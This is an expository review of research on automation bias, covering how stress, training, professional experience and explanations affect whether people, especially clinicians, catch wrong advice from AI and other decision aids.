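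*The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress* reports that people who worked with automated agents concentrated on immediate concerns and found it hard to consider several options. That resembles narrowed attention, but the researchers attribute it to working with the agents. To show what stress adds, they would need to compare stressed and calm people using the same agents.

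Most other evidence about "stress" and AI advice comes from studies that used deadlines, sleep loss, extra tasks or small payments. These may be stressful, but they also change how much time, alertness or motivation people have. A convincing experiment would put some participants under acute stress and leave others calm, confirm the difference with a stress rating or a bodily measure, and then give both groups the same correct and wrong advice. None of the experiments described here did all of this.

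### Trauma care in simulation and in practice

Emergency teams treating severely injured patients work under acute stress. TraumaFlow, a tablet program, guides them through treatment guidelines step by step. It uses fixed rules instead of AI, but the same question applies of whether people follow advice in an emergency.

*In vitro evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support system* (Vogel, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) tested TraumaFlow with 11 final-year medical students and three residents. Each participant led the treatment of two simulated patients, the first without TraumaFlow and the second with it. One patient had been beaten and had a collapsed lung and internal bleeding, and the other had fallen six metres from a scaffold. An assessor gave one point for each of 12 critical tasks.

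The average score rose from 6.6 without TraumaFlow to 11.6 with it. All 14 participants made at least one relevant error without the program, and four did with it. Participants always used the program on their second case, so practice could account for some of the gain. Vogel and colleagues alternated which patient came second, which rules out an easier second patient as the explanation. The scoring criteria came from the same guidelines as the program's prompts, so the score measures how well participants followed those guidelines. Following them is useful for inexperienced staff, but the score does not measure whether participants would notice a bad prompt.

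Vogel and colleagues also reported that TraumaFlow reduced "mental stress" from 72 to 55 (p = 0.041). These scores appear to be NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand, which measure workload, not stress. Mental demand was the only one of the six NASA-TLX ratings to change significantly. If the ratings were independent and TraumaFlow had no effect, at least one of the six would show a p-value that low about a fifth of the time. Overall workload fell from 57 to 48, but not significantly.

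*Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* (Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of the program with 30 real patients at a trauma centre in Leipzig. This time the program did not reduce workload. The average score was 35.0 with TraumaFlow and 34.7 in ten cases without it, and mental demand did not differ significantly. The trial also found no objective improvement in performance, but it did not repeat the 12-point assessment, so it cannot show how much of the gain in simulation would occur with real patients. The clearest benefit was in record-keeping. Doctors fully completed 82% of the items in the TraumaFlow record, compared with 74% on the paper form for the same patients.

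An observer recorded 74 occasions when the program recommended something the team had not yet done or had decided against. The team acted on 37% of these prompts, for example by placing a second intravenous line or examining the whole body. Another 16% were inappropriate, such as advice to immobilise the neck of a patient with no sign of a neck injury. The team neither followed nor discussed the remaining 47%. The most commonly neglected advice was to give tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in cases where it might have been indicated.

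If the inappropriate prompts are excluded, the team ignored about 35 of 62, or 56%. The observer did not count the many recommendations that the team carried out without prompting, so this is not the overall rate at which the team ignored the program's advice. Some of the ignored advice may also have been wrong for the patient. Still, these figures are evidence against the idea that people in an emergency simply do what a computer tells them.

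Stress is only one possible reason for the neglect. In the simulation, the team leader held the tablet, but in the real cases, a resident using it might have had to interrupt the rest of the team to pass on a prompt. Ten of the 18 residents used the program only once, and some found its frequent prompts tiring. Workload scores were also lower in the real cases than in the simulated ones, perhaps because many of the patients had fairly minor injuries. This suggests that testing an aid in a real emergency department is not always more stressful than testing it in a simulation.

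### Raising the stakes

Experimenters cannot make volunteers responsible for a patient's life, so they usually raise the stakes with money. Strickland and colleagues set a financial penalty for following wrong advice in their aircraft task. Everyone faced the same penalty, so the experiment could not show how much of the participants' caution the penalty caused.

Researchers varied the payment in experiments where online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one condition, the researchers presented the bonus as money that workers could lose. In another, workers had 30 seconds per review and risked missing the bonus if they ran out of time. The AI gave its answer with no explanation, with the words that had influenced it highlighted, or with a rationale written by a language model.

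The prospect of losing money made people slower but hardly more accurate. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Extra effort could not help much on this task, because people are barely better than chance at spotting deceptive reviews. Many participants looked for typing errors or vague descriptions, and eight tried to sense human emotion in the text.

The deadline harmed decisions more. Participants took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 without a deadline, which was faster than the limit required. With either kind of explanation, they became less likely to correct a wrong first answer when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a correct one when the AI was wrong. Together, these declines mean that people had become worse at telling good advice from bad. The researchers describe the change as greater reliance on the AI, and one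 participant admitted to just going along with it in the timed rounds, but greater reliance alone would have led people to accept more of the correct advice too.

Pressure also changed which explanation worked best. Without pressure, the written rationales helped people use the advice more appropriately, but either the threat of a loss or the deadline removed this benefit. Highlighting made people less willing to accept correct advice without pressure, perhaps because it often picked out meaningless words such as "is". The threat of a loss reduced this problem, but people still did no better than with no explanation. An earlier experiment with a similar interface found that highlighting helped, so the ranking of explanations may not hold even for hotel reviews.

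Attitudes to risk did not predict how people used the advice. The two measures of these attitudes gave opposite results for the same people, so they may not have captured the attitudes well. Trust in this particular AI did predict use of its advice, which it did not in the study of army aviators. Ten participants said they began to rely on the AI after it agreed with their first few judgements. On a task where people are close to guessing, such agreement is weak evidence that the AI is right.

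Despite these results, high stakes might still make the doctor more careful. A worried participant could study a hotel review for another minute and find nothing that settled the question, whereas the doctor's ECG contains the change that contradicts the AI. Extra care could therefore prevent an error, if she has time to look at the ECG and still knows how to read it.

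## Training and professional experience

Looking at the ECG again helps the doctor only if she knows what to look for. Three kinds of training before her shift might help her catch the AI's mistakes. She could practice reading ECGs to get better at the task itself. She could learn the weaknesses of this particular aid, such as a type of patient it often gets wrong. Or she could take a general course about AI and learn, for instance, that language models can sound confident when they are wrong.

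Signal detection theory shows why these lessons could have different effects. In the earlier example, the AI was right 80% of the time and the rested doctor's sensitivity was 2. Suppose a fifth of her patients have had a heart attack. The AI is right for only 40% of these patients, because old damage distorts the trace, but it is right for 90% of the others, so its overall accuracy is still 80%.

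The table compares three results of training, using illustrative values. In the first, practice raises her sensitivity to 2.5. In the second, she learns where the AI is weak and uses the best criterion for each group of patients. In the third, a general course makes her so wary that she treats the AI as if it were right only 60% of the time.

| What the doctor has learned | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
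|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 95% | 38% | 89% |
| To read ECGs better | 96% | 24% | 92% |
| Which patients the AI gets wrong | 96% | 28% | 91% |
| To be wary of AI in general | 89% | 21% | 87% |

Like the overly suspicious user described earlier, the wary doctor catches the most errors but rejects so much correct advice that she would have done better without the course. Knowing where the AI is weak instead lets her doubt its advice for some patients and rely on it more for the rest.

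### Meeting failures in training

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested whether people learn an aid's weaknesses better by seeing it fail than by being told it can. In their first study, 24 participants learned to work with an aid that diagnosed faults in a version of the simulated life-support system from the sleep-loss experiment. All of them were told that the aid could fail, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. Across both groups, 21% still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

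The participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses learned to doubt them, but while it reported no fault, they checked the system no more than the others did. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey therefore ran a companion study with the opposite kind of failure (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008).

The analysis used data from 23 engineering students. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for about half the students and reported all ten for the rest. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter then told them how well they had done, so nobody in the first group could overlook the aid's misses. Both groups also heard a warning that the aid could fail and that they should check it.

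The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, those who had experienced misses opened about 19 readings a minute and the others about 14. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students who had experienced misses failed to notice before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 80% of those who had heard only the warning.

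By the second fault that the AI missed, the gap had almost closed, with 18% of the first group and 22% of the second failing to notice. The second group had evidently learned from a single failure during the test what the first had learned in training. The main benefit of the training was therefore that people learned the lesson where a mistake did no harm. A doctor without this training might learn it only when her AI fails to flag a patient's heart attack.

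The training made no difference to how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. After missing two faults during the test session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, and 74% of the students followed it, in nearly equal proportions in the two groups. With 23 students, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect on diagnoses, but any effect was clearly much smaller than the one on missed faults.

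Bahner and colleagues consider it partly desirable that people distinguish between an aid's functions, because one function can be reliable when another is not. In their study both functions could fail, and the warning was not enough to make students check both. They recommend that training include failures of every main function. This is practical for an aid that raises alarms and names faults, but it would be much harder for a language model that summarises records, suggests diagnoses and drafts treatment plans, because the model can fail in more ways than a trainer could stage.

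### Trust recovers before checking declines

Manzey and colleagues then studied how the effect of a failure develops over time. They trained 88 engineering students for about four hours to diagnose faults by hand, and admitted only those who passed a test. The students then worked with an aid they knew was reliable but imperfect. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then saw either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

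In the longer session, students' trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Over the two hours, students who had seen the failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for those who had not. This difference did not shrink as trust recovered, so trust ratings were again a poor guide to what people did.

Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the true benefit of having seen a failure could be much smaller than it looks. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

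Manzey and colleagues had expected a long run of correct diagnoses to make students careless. But among students who had seen no failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after twenty. Among those who had seen a failure, none followed it after five correct diagnoses and two did after twenty. That increase would be consistent with the effect of seeing a failure wearing off, but two errors are far too few to show it.

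Checking more did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and questioned them, four of these five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when the display had shown it was much too low. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had also opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error had spent longer on the readings that contradicted the aid's diagnosis.

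This limits what a trainer can learn from a record of clicks. A hospital could teach the doctor to open the ECG every time and find that she always did, even though she only glanced at it with the AI's answer already in mind. The trainer would learn more by asking her what the ECG showed, as the researchers asked their students.

### The claim that training cannot prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments support this for instructions. All the students heard that the aid could fail, but many of those who received only this warning still overlooked a fault the aid had missed or followed its wrong diagnosis.

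The claim is too strong if it means that training with real failures has no effect. In the experiment with 88 students, errors fell from 20% to 5% after one earlier failure. Some errors remained, so "cannot prevent" is defensible if it means "cannot eliminate". Manzey co-wrote the review and led the experiments, and the 2012 paper cites the review when it suggests using practical experience of failures in training. There is probably less disagreement than the wording of the claim implies.

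The review's attentional account also helps explain why the lesson was so narrow. If people make these errors because they have withdrawn attention from something that seems not to need it, a failure should bring their attention back to whatever failed, but it gives them no particular reason to look elsewhere. A general warning does not direct their attention to anything specific.

### Courses about AI

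Hospitals can buy a general course on AI more easily than they can stage failures of each system they use. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed such a course. The course lasted 20 hours and covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

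In the summer of 2025, the physicians worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) along with their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

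Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed recommendations also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the whole difference came from the other three, where the score would be about 23 points lower and the share of correct first choices about 29 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so time pressure is not an obvious explanation.

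The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of teaching. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, since all 58 participants had received training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. This shows how much trained physicians can gain from a language model, but training may account for none of that gain or most of it.

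Qazi and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI. The large gain in the earlier trial suggests that their physicians may have scored higher with partly flawed advice than they would have alone, although the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. More recently, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a reminder-like intervention on 72 physicians, who had also all received AI training.

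To find out what a general course does, researchers would have to assign some physicians to take it and others to wait, then give both groups the same correct and incorrect advice. The course might make physicians too wary, like the doctor in the table.

Teaching people about their own limits may not be enough either. People who perform poorly at a task often overrate themselves, which could make them reject good advice. In one experiment, a tutorial helped participants judge their own performance more accurately, but they did not rely on an AI more appropriately. Someone who knows they are often wrong still has to work out which of the AI's answers to accept.

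### Explanations as a form of training

An explanation can support a single decision and also teach the person making it. If the AI marks the part of the trace that led to its recommendation, the doctor may gradually learn what the AI responds to, and perhaps where it goes wrong. Alami compared learning from explanations during the task with conventional guided training. Training reduced blind reliance on AI recommendations, and real-time training based on explanations could be as effective as guided training at improving performance and calibrating trust in the system.

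This is encouraging for employers, because people could learn while they work and without an instructor. But finding no difference between two methods is good evidence that they are equally good only if the experiment was large enough to detect a difference that matters. Experiments also need to test people after the explanations are removed, because someone who performs well only while the explanations are on the screen may not have learned anything they could apply when an explanation is missing or misleading.

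A quality-control experiment combined explanations, workload and training about an AI system's failures. Only some participants learned about the failures beforehand. All of them then inspected items using the system's recommendations, under quotas that ranged from light to heavy. Explanations made participants more accurate when the quota was light or moderate, but only if they had received the training.

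A plausible reason is that an explanation gives people something to check, while training teaches them to recognize a suspicious one. Without that knowledge, they may mainly find the advice more acceptable because it comes with an explanation. Explanations did increase reliance when quotas were light. Training also seems to have limits, since the improvement in accuracy did not extend to the heaviest quotas. The researcher concluded that explanations should not replace training, particularly for people with a high workload.

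### Professional experience

People mostly learn the task during their years in a profession, so experience should raise their sensitivity and make wrong advice easier to notice. But more experienced people may also be older, hold more senior posts or have different attitudes to AI, and any of these could affect how they use it.

In the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. The researchers sorted the 28 experts into four bands, from under five to over fifteen years of experience. Each step up was associated with a fall of 0.06 in the reliance score, which runs from 0 to 1. For someone with average confidence, their model implies a score of about 0.65 in the lowest band and 0.47 in the highest. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the estimate depends mainly on the eight experts with five to ten years' experience and the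 fifteen with more than fifteen.

Lower reliance does not necessarily mean better judgement about which advice to follow. Experienced pathologists may also score lower on reliance because their estimates are more consistent from one occasion to the next. Less reliance might have helped in borderline cases. In 67 assessments, an expert followed the AI across the 25% threshold for DNA testing, which corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Over all the images, though, the AI reduced the experts' average error, so those who relied on it least may have missed some of the benefit.

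Experts who were more confident when they worked alone relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence while using the AI may increase reliance on it. It is just as plausible that reliance increases confidence, because people may feel surer of an answer when the AI's estimate is close to it. Average confidence rose from 3.30 without the AI to 3.64 with it. A hospital that used confidence to decide who could safely work with an AI would therefore need to measure it before people saw any advice.

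A mammography experiment provides clearer evidence because the researchers controlled which advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes this experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

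| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was correct | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. Moderate experience helped very little. The aid's first suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to rely on it, and an aid in ordinary practice might be wrong less often than this one.

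The three groups performed almost equally well when the advice was correct, so a good aid can hide large differences in skill. Based on the figures in the table, if the aid were right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 77% for the inexperienced radiologists and 80% for the very experienced ones.

In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when they saw fluent explanations of wrong advice, while such explanations lowered other participants' accuracy by about 21%. Medical students were more likely than experienced doctors to defer to wrong advice, despite having some clinical knowledge. The report calls expertise a "firewall", but this is hard to reconcile with the mammography results or with the trial by Qazi and colleagues, where licensed physicians did considerably worse when some of the advice was wrong.

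Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. A physician can check a written rationale against what she knows about a disease, and may easily spot a false step in the reasoning. A suspicion rating for a mammogram gives a radiologist much less to check, and radiologists often disagree about such ratings themselves. Experience probably protects people most when it lets them find a specific fault in the advice. If so, an experienced doctor should be good at noticing when an AI has missed a clear change in an ECG, but less good at catching its errors when the trace is ambiguous.

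### What people learn from working with an aid

Working with an aid gives people experience, but it does not always maintain the skill they need to check the aid. In the earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students worked by hand or with one of three aids. All three aids diagnosed faults, and the most automated one also made the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. After the researchers switched the aids off, students who had used the less automated aids controlled the faulty system better by hand than they had at the start, but those who had used the most automated aid did not improve in the same way.

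Skill in diagnosing faults improved in every group. The students kept opening more than 90% of the readings they needed to check each diagnosis, so they kept practising. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which saved effort without much loss. They were less careful with the most complicated faults, where checking required them to intervene in the system, especially if they had the most automated aid. The doctor checks the AI by reading the ECG, which is also her main skill. If she stops reading ECGs herself, she loses the practice she needs to notice when the AI is wrong.

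People could also learn an aid's weaknesses by seeing how its recommendations turn out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians, recruited through an online platform, in two experiments. The physicians averaged 13 years' experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second. Each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

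The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

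| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own choices helped make the AI look right. In the first experiment, they gave the effective drug to fewer of the patients labeled "low sensitivity", so fewer of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 14 of 30 patients with that label would recover, compared with about 19 of 30 in the other group. To discover that the label meant nothing, a physician had to compare the two groups using only the patients who had received the drug.

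Even a physician who did this perfectly would have had limited evidence. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance could easily produce a difference of more than 20 percentage points in their recovery rates. A physician who reasonably believed at the start that the AI knew something could therefore have kept part of that belief. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been a sensible response to an unfamiliar disease, and that the physicians did not know whether anyone had tested the system.

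The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. Treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate, so a physician who compared them would have had good reason to doubt that the drug was even moderately effective. Both ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians based their ratings on how often patients recovered after taking the drug and did not consider how often they recovered without it.

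An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern in members of the public. Medical experience evidently did not remove the problem, although the researchers did not compare the two groups directly. The disease was invented, which made most medical knowledge irrelevant, so the experiments do not contradict the finding that experienced doctors are better at spotting a faulty diagnosis. The experiments show that doctors may fail to discover an aid's weakness from results alone, even with immediate feedback on every patient. In an emergency department, feedback is slower and often never arrives.

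Attitudes did not explain who followed the labels in the first experiment. Neither physicians' general views of AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability had a detectable effect on how they used the drug. Selecting staff who are sceptical of AI would therefore be a doubtful substitute for training.

In the Berlin experiments, Bahner and colleagues made sure that students noticed each failure and told them what they had missed, whereas the physicians had to infer the failure from a pattern across many patients. This difference is useful for designing such training, because more time with a fallible aid may teach people little unless someone shows them when it was wrong.

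### Lasting effects and effects under load

Failure training is the only kind that experiments have repeatedly shown to change checking, and it did so only for the function that failed. People with more task experience tend to catch more wrong advice, but even the most experienced still miss much of it. No experiment described here shows that a general course on AI improves checking or helps people catch more wrong advice.

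There is little evidence about how long the effects of training last. Bahner and colleagues tested their students for 100 minutes on the day of the training, and Manzey and colleagues followed theirs for two hours in one session. Manzey and colleagues note that laboratory experiments compress into hours what develops over months or years at work. If a doctor gets one wrong recommendation in training and then hundreds of correct ones at work, the correct ones might undo the lesson, but none of these studies retested people after a few weeks.

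It is also mostly unknown whether training still works under a heavy workload. The Berlin students had much the same small extra tasks as participants in the sleep-loss experiment, so failure training can have an effect even when people have some other work to do. But the researchers did not vary that load. Rosbach and colleagues used a countdown for half of their images but analysed experience separately from time pressure, so their results do not show whether experience protected people when they were hurried. The quality-control experiment did vary the load, and combining training with explanations helped only under light and moderate quotas.

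In principle, knowing an aid's weak spot should be especially valuable on a busy evening. In the calculation at the start of this section, this knowledge raises the rested doctor's accuracy from 89% to 91%. If a hard day halves her sensitivity to 1, it raises her accuracy from 81% to 86%. Patients with an earlier heart attack are a fifth of the total but account for 60% of the AI's errors. With fourteen people waiting, she would have about three traces to examine with special care, which is far more realistic than checking all fourteen equally well.

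That gain depends on the doctor remembering the weak spot and acting on it when she is busy. To test this, a study would need to train some doctors with the aid's typical failures and give others only a warning, then have both groups work under light and heavy load, once soon afterwards and again some weeks later. If the effect faded, a hospital could repeat the lesson by occasionally inserting a known error into practice cases and telling the doctor straight away whether she had caught it.

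## What an explanation costs and when it helps

Even if the doctor has learned that the AI is often wrong about patients who have had a heart attack, she still has to check its advice about them. Whether an explanation helps her do so depends on how much time and attention it takes and whether it can reveal a mistake.

### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments on explainable AI (XAI). Participants sorted cases into categories, with separate groups working with and without explanations. People who received advice with an explanation outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but they outperformed people who received the advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gain from adding an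 explanation would be 0.9 percentage points.

Even this average may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the average fell to 0.07 and no longer differed significantly from zero (p = 0.06). Common concerns about bias were that researchers had not reported how they assigned people to groups, or had excluded participants afterwards.

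The type of explanation made no reliable difference. The gain over advice alone was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features influenced the AI and 0.07 for those that showed similar cases. It was −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer.

An average effect on accuracy can hide changes in how people use advice. The rested user described earlier was 88% accurate with an 80% accurate AI, following 95% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Suppose one explanation makes her more sceptical, so that she follows 92.5% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Another makes her more trusting, so that she follows 97.5% and 50%. Her accuracy is still 88% in both cases, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that neither explanation had any effect. Haag also points out that accuracy doesn't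 measure decision time or mental load, which matter a great deal to someone with fourteen patients waiting.

Most of the experiments in Haag's average found little effect on accuracy. The average does not seem to hide large benefits and large harms that cancel out, because removing five unusual comparisons out of 68 left it almost unchanged and eliminated most of the variation between experiments. Explanations may have had little effect because researchers had mostly tested them in situations where reading them saved people little effort.

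### Checking a route through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when they made checking an AI's answer much easier than doing the task unaided. But if an AI answers a question about a passage and gives its reasons in writing, checking those reasons may take as much effort as reading the passage. A person who wants to save effort will then accept the answer, and one who wants to be right may as well do the task alone.

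In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was the route to that exit, highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The mazes in the first experiment were grids of 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. The highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too.

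The second experiment is the most convincing, because it changed how hard the explanation was to check without changing the information in it. Some people saw the route written beside the maze as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). They overrelied more than people who saw it highlighted, and about as much as people who had no explanation.

The third experiment made the AI's mistakes obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, but they saw only about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true rate of overreliance could be as high as 7%. A real aid could add the blue line only if it could detect its own mistake, and then it would be better to correct the mistake.

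The other two experiments dealt with payoffs. People overrelied less when they received 50 cents for each correct maze than when they received one cent. People also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to check, and on explanations for harder mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice that depends on effort and reward, rather than an inevitable bias.

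Mazes are an unusually favourable case, though. Anyone who follows the highlighted route to the end can see whether it crosses a wall, and so whether the AI is right. Participants had also practised with immediate feedback. A higher payoff encourages people to check, but that only helps if checking can show whether the AI is right, which was rarely the case in the hotel-review experiments.

### A rule for reading

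The earlier rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile can also describe the choice to read an explanation. The version here is an illustration, and Vasconcelos and colleagues did not fit it to their data. A person reads the explanation if

q · d · L > λ · t

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that reading would reveal the error, L is the loss from following wrong advice, t is the reading time in seconds, and λ is the value of a second spent on something else. What counts for the choice is what the person believes these quantities to be.

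Suppose q is 0.1 and L is 100. A calm user values a second at 0.2, and a busy user values it at 0.8. The table compares a full explanation with a shorter one that reveals fewer errors.

| Explanation | Expected benefit | Cost to calm user | Cost to busy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, d = 0.5 | 5 | 2 (reads) | 8 (skips) |
| 4 seconds, d = 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.8 (reads) | 3.2 (reads) |

The full explanation is slightly better for the calm user, with a net gain of 3 compared with 2.7 for the short one. The busy user gains nothing from the full explanation because she never reads it. If users are busy for more than 30% of their decisions, the short version reveals more errors overall. An experimenter who tested both versions only on calm people would choose the wrong one for a department that is usually crowded.

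Training can change two of these quantities. Practice at the task raises d, because a skilled reader learns more from the same marked section of an ECG. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports a similar difference in skin diagnosis, where non-experts deferred to AI assistance even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

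Learning about the aid's failures changes a person's estimate of q. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong about 60% of patients with a previous heart attack and 10% of the others. If the doctor knows this, the expected benefit of reading the full explanation is 30 for the first group, well above its cost of 8 on a busy evening, so she reads it. For the other patients the benefit is 5, so she skips it. If she didn't know this, she would use the overall error rate of 20%, which gives a benefit of 10 for every patient, and she would read every explanation. If the evening got a little busier and the cost rose above 10, she would read none.

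Long experience with a good aid has the opposite effect. The busy user stops reading even the short explanation once she believes the AI is wrong less than about 9% of the time. If training raised d for that explanation from 0.35 to 0.5, she would keep reading until she believed the error rate was below 6.4%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes the same problem for employers, who must pay sharply more to ensure consistent checking as the AI becomes more reliable. In the inequality, if q falls from 10% to 1%, L has to be ten times as large to keep people reading.

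Someone who thinks a task is unimportant will also put a low value on L. This may explain the finding in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) that drone operators' use of explanations depended on the task's priority.

The rule assumes that people can estimate d before they read, but they can only guess it from earlier explanations. If the doctor has learned nothing useful from twenty explanations in a row, she may reasonably skip the next one, even if it would have revealed a mistake. The rule also assumes that an unread explanation does no harm and that reading one never makes a decision worse, but both assumptions can be wrong.

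### Difficult because it is long, or because it is unclear

A large maze takes a lot of effort to solve, but it has one definite answer. Many professional decisions are instead difficult because more than one answer seems plausible. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*.

Two hundred online participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI's answer appeared above the text. About half also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for or against that answer.

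The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

where 0.2 is the smallest possible value of a with five options. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people are evenly split. Fourteen biographies with wrong AI answers were used to measure overreliance, and their scores ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where only 47% did. In a pre-study, the most popular answer to each had differed from the AI's, so participants who gave the AI's answer had probably been influenced by it.

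Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when biographies were easy to classify. The benefit disappeared as the decisions became harder, and for the hardest ones explanations may have increased overreliance. The researchers had expected no effect on easy decisions, because they thought people would hardly need the AI. A likely reason for the benefit is that someone who can already tell that a biography describes a surgeon will notice when the AI has based a different answer on an irrelevant word. If the biography could describe either a surgeon or a physician, the highlighted words may look like good evidence for whichever answer the AI gives.

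In the inequality, d was high only where people could have caught the error themselves. That would be discouraging for hospitals, which want help with unclear cases. But the evidence comes from only fourteen biographies, many of them moderately difficult, and participants earned a bonus of just a penny per correct answer. Doctors with more at stake might study the highlighted words more closely.

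These results are consistent with the maze experiments. A highlighted route saves effort and people can check it conclusively, whereas a highlighted word shows what influenced the AI but not whether it should have.

The same limit may be why explanations made no difference in the EEG experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Its 34 participants identified objects in blurred images, and in one of two sessions a heatmap showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. A heatmap can highlight the part of a blurred image that contains a dog, but the person still has to recognise the dog. With only 34 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed a small benefit.

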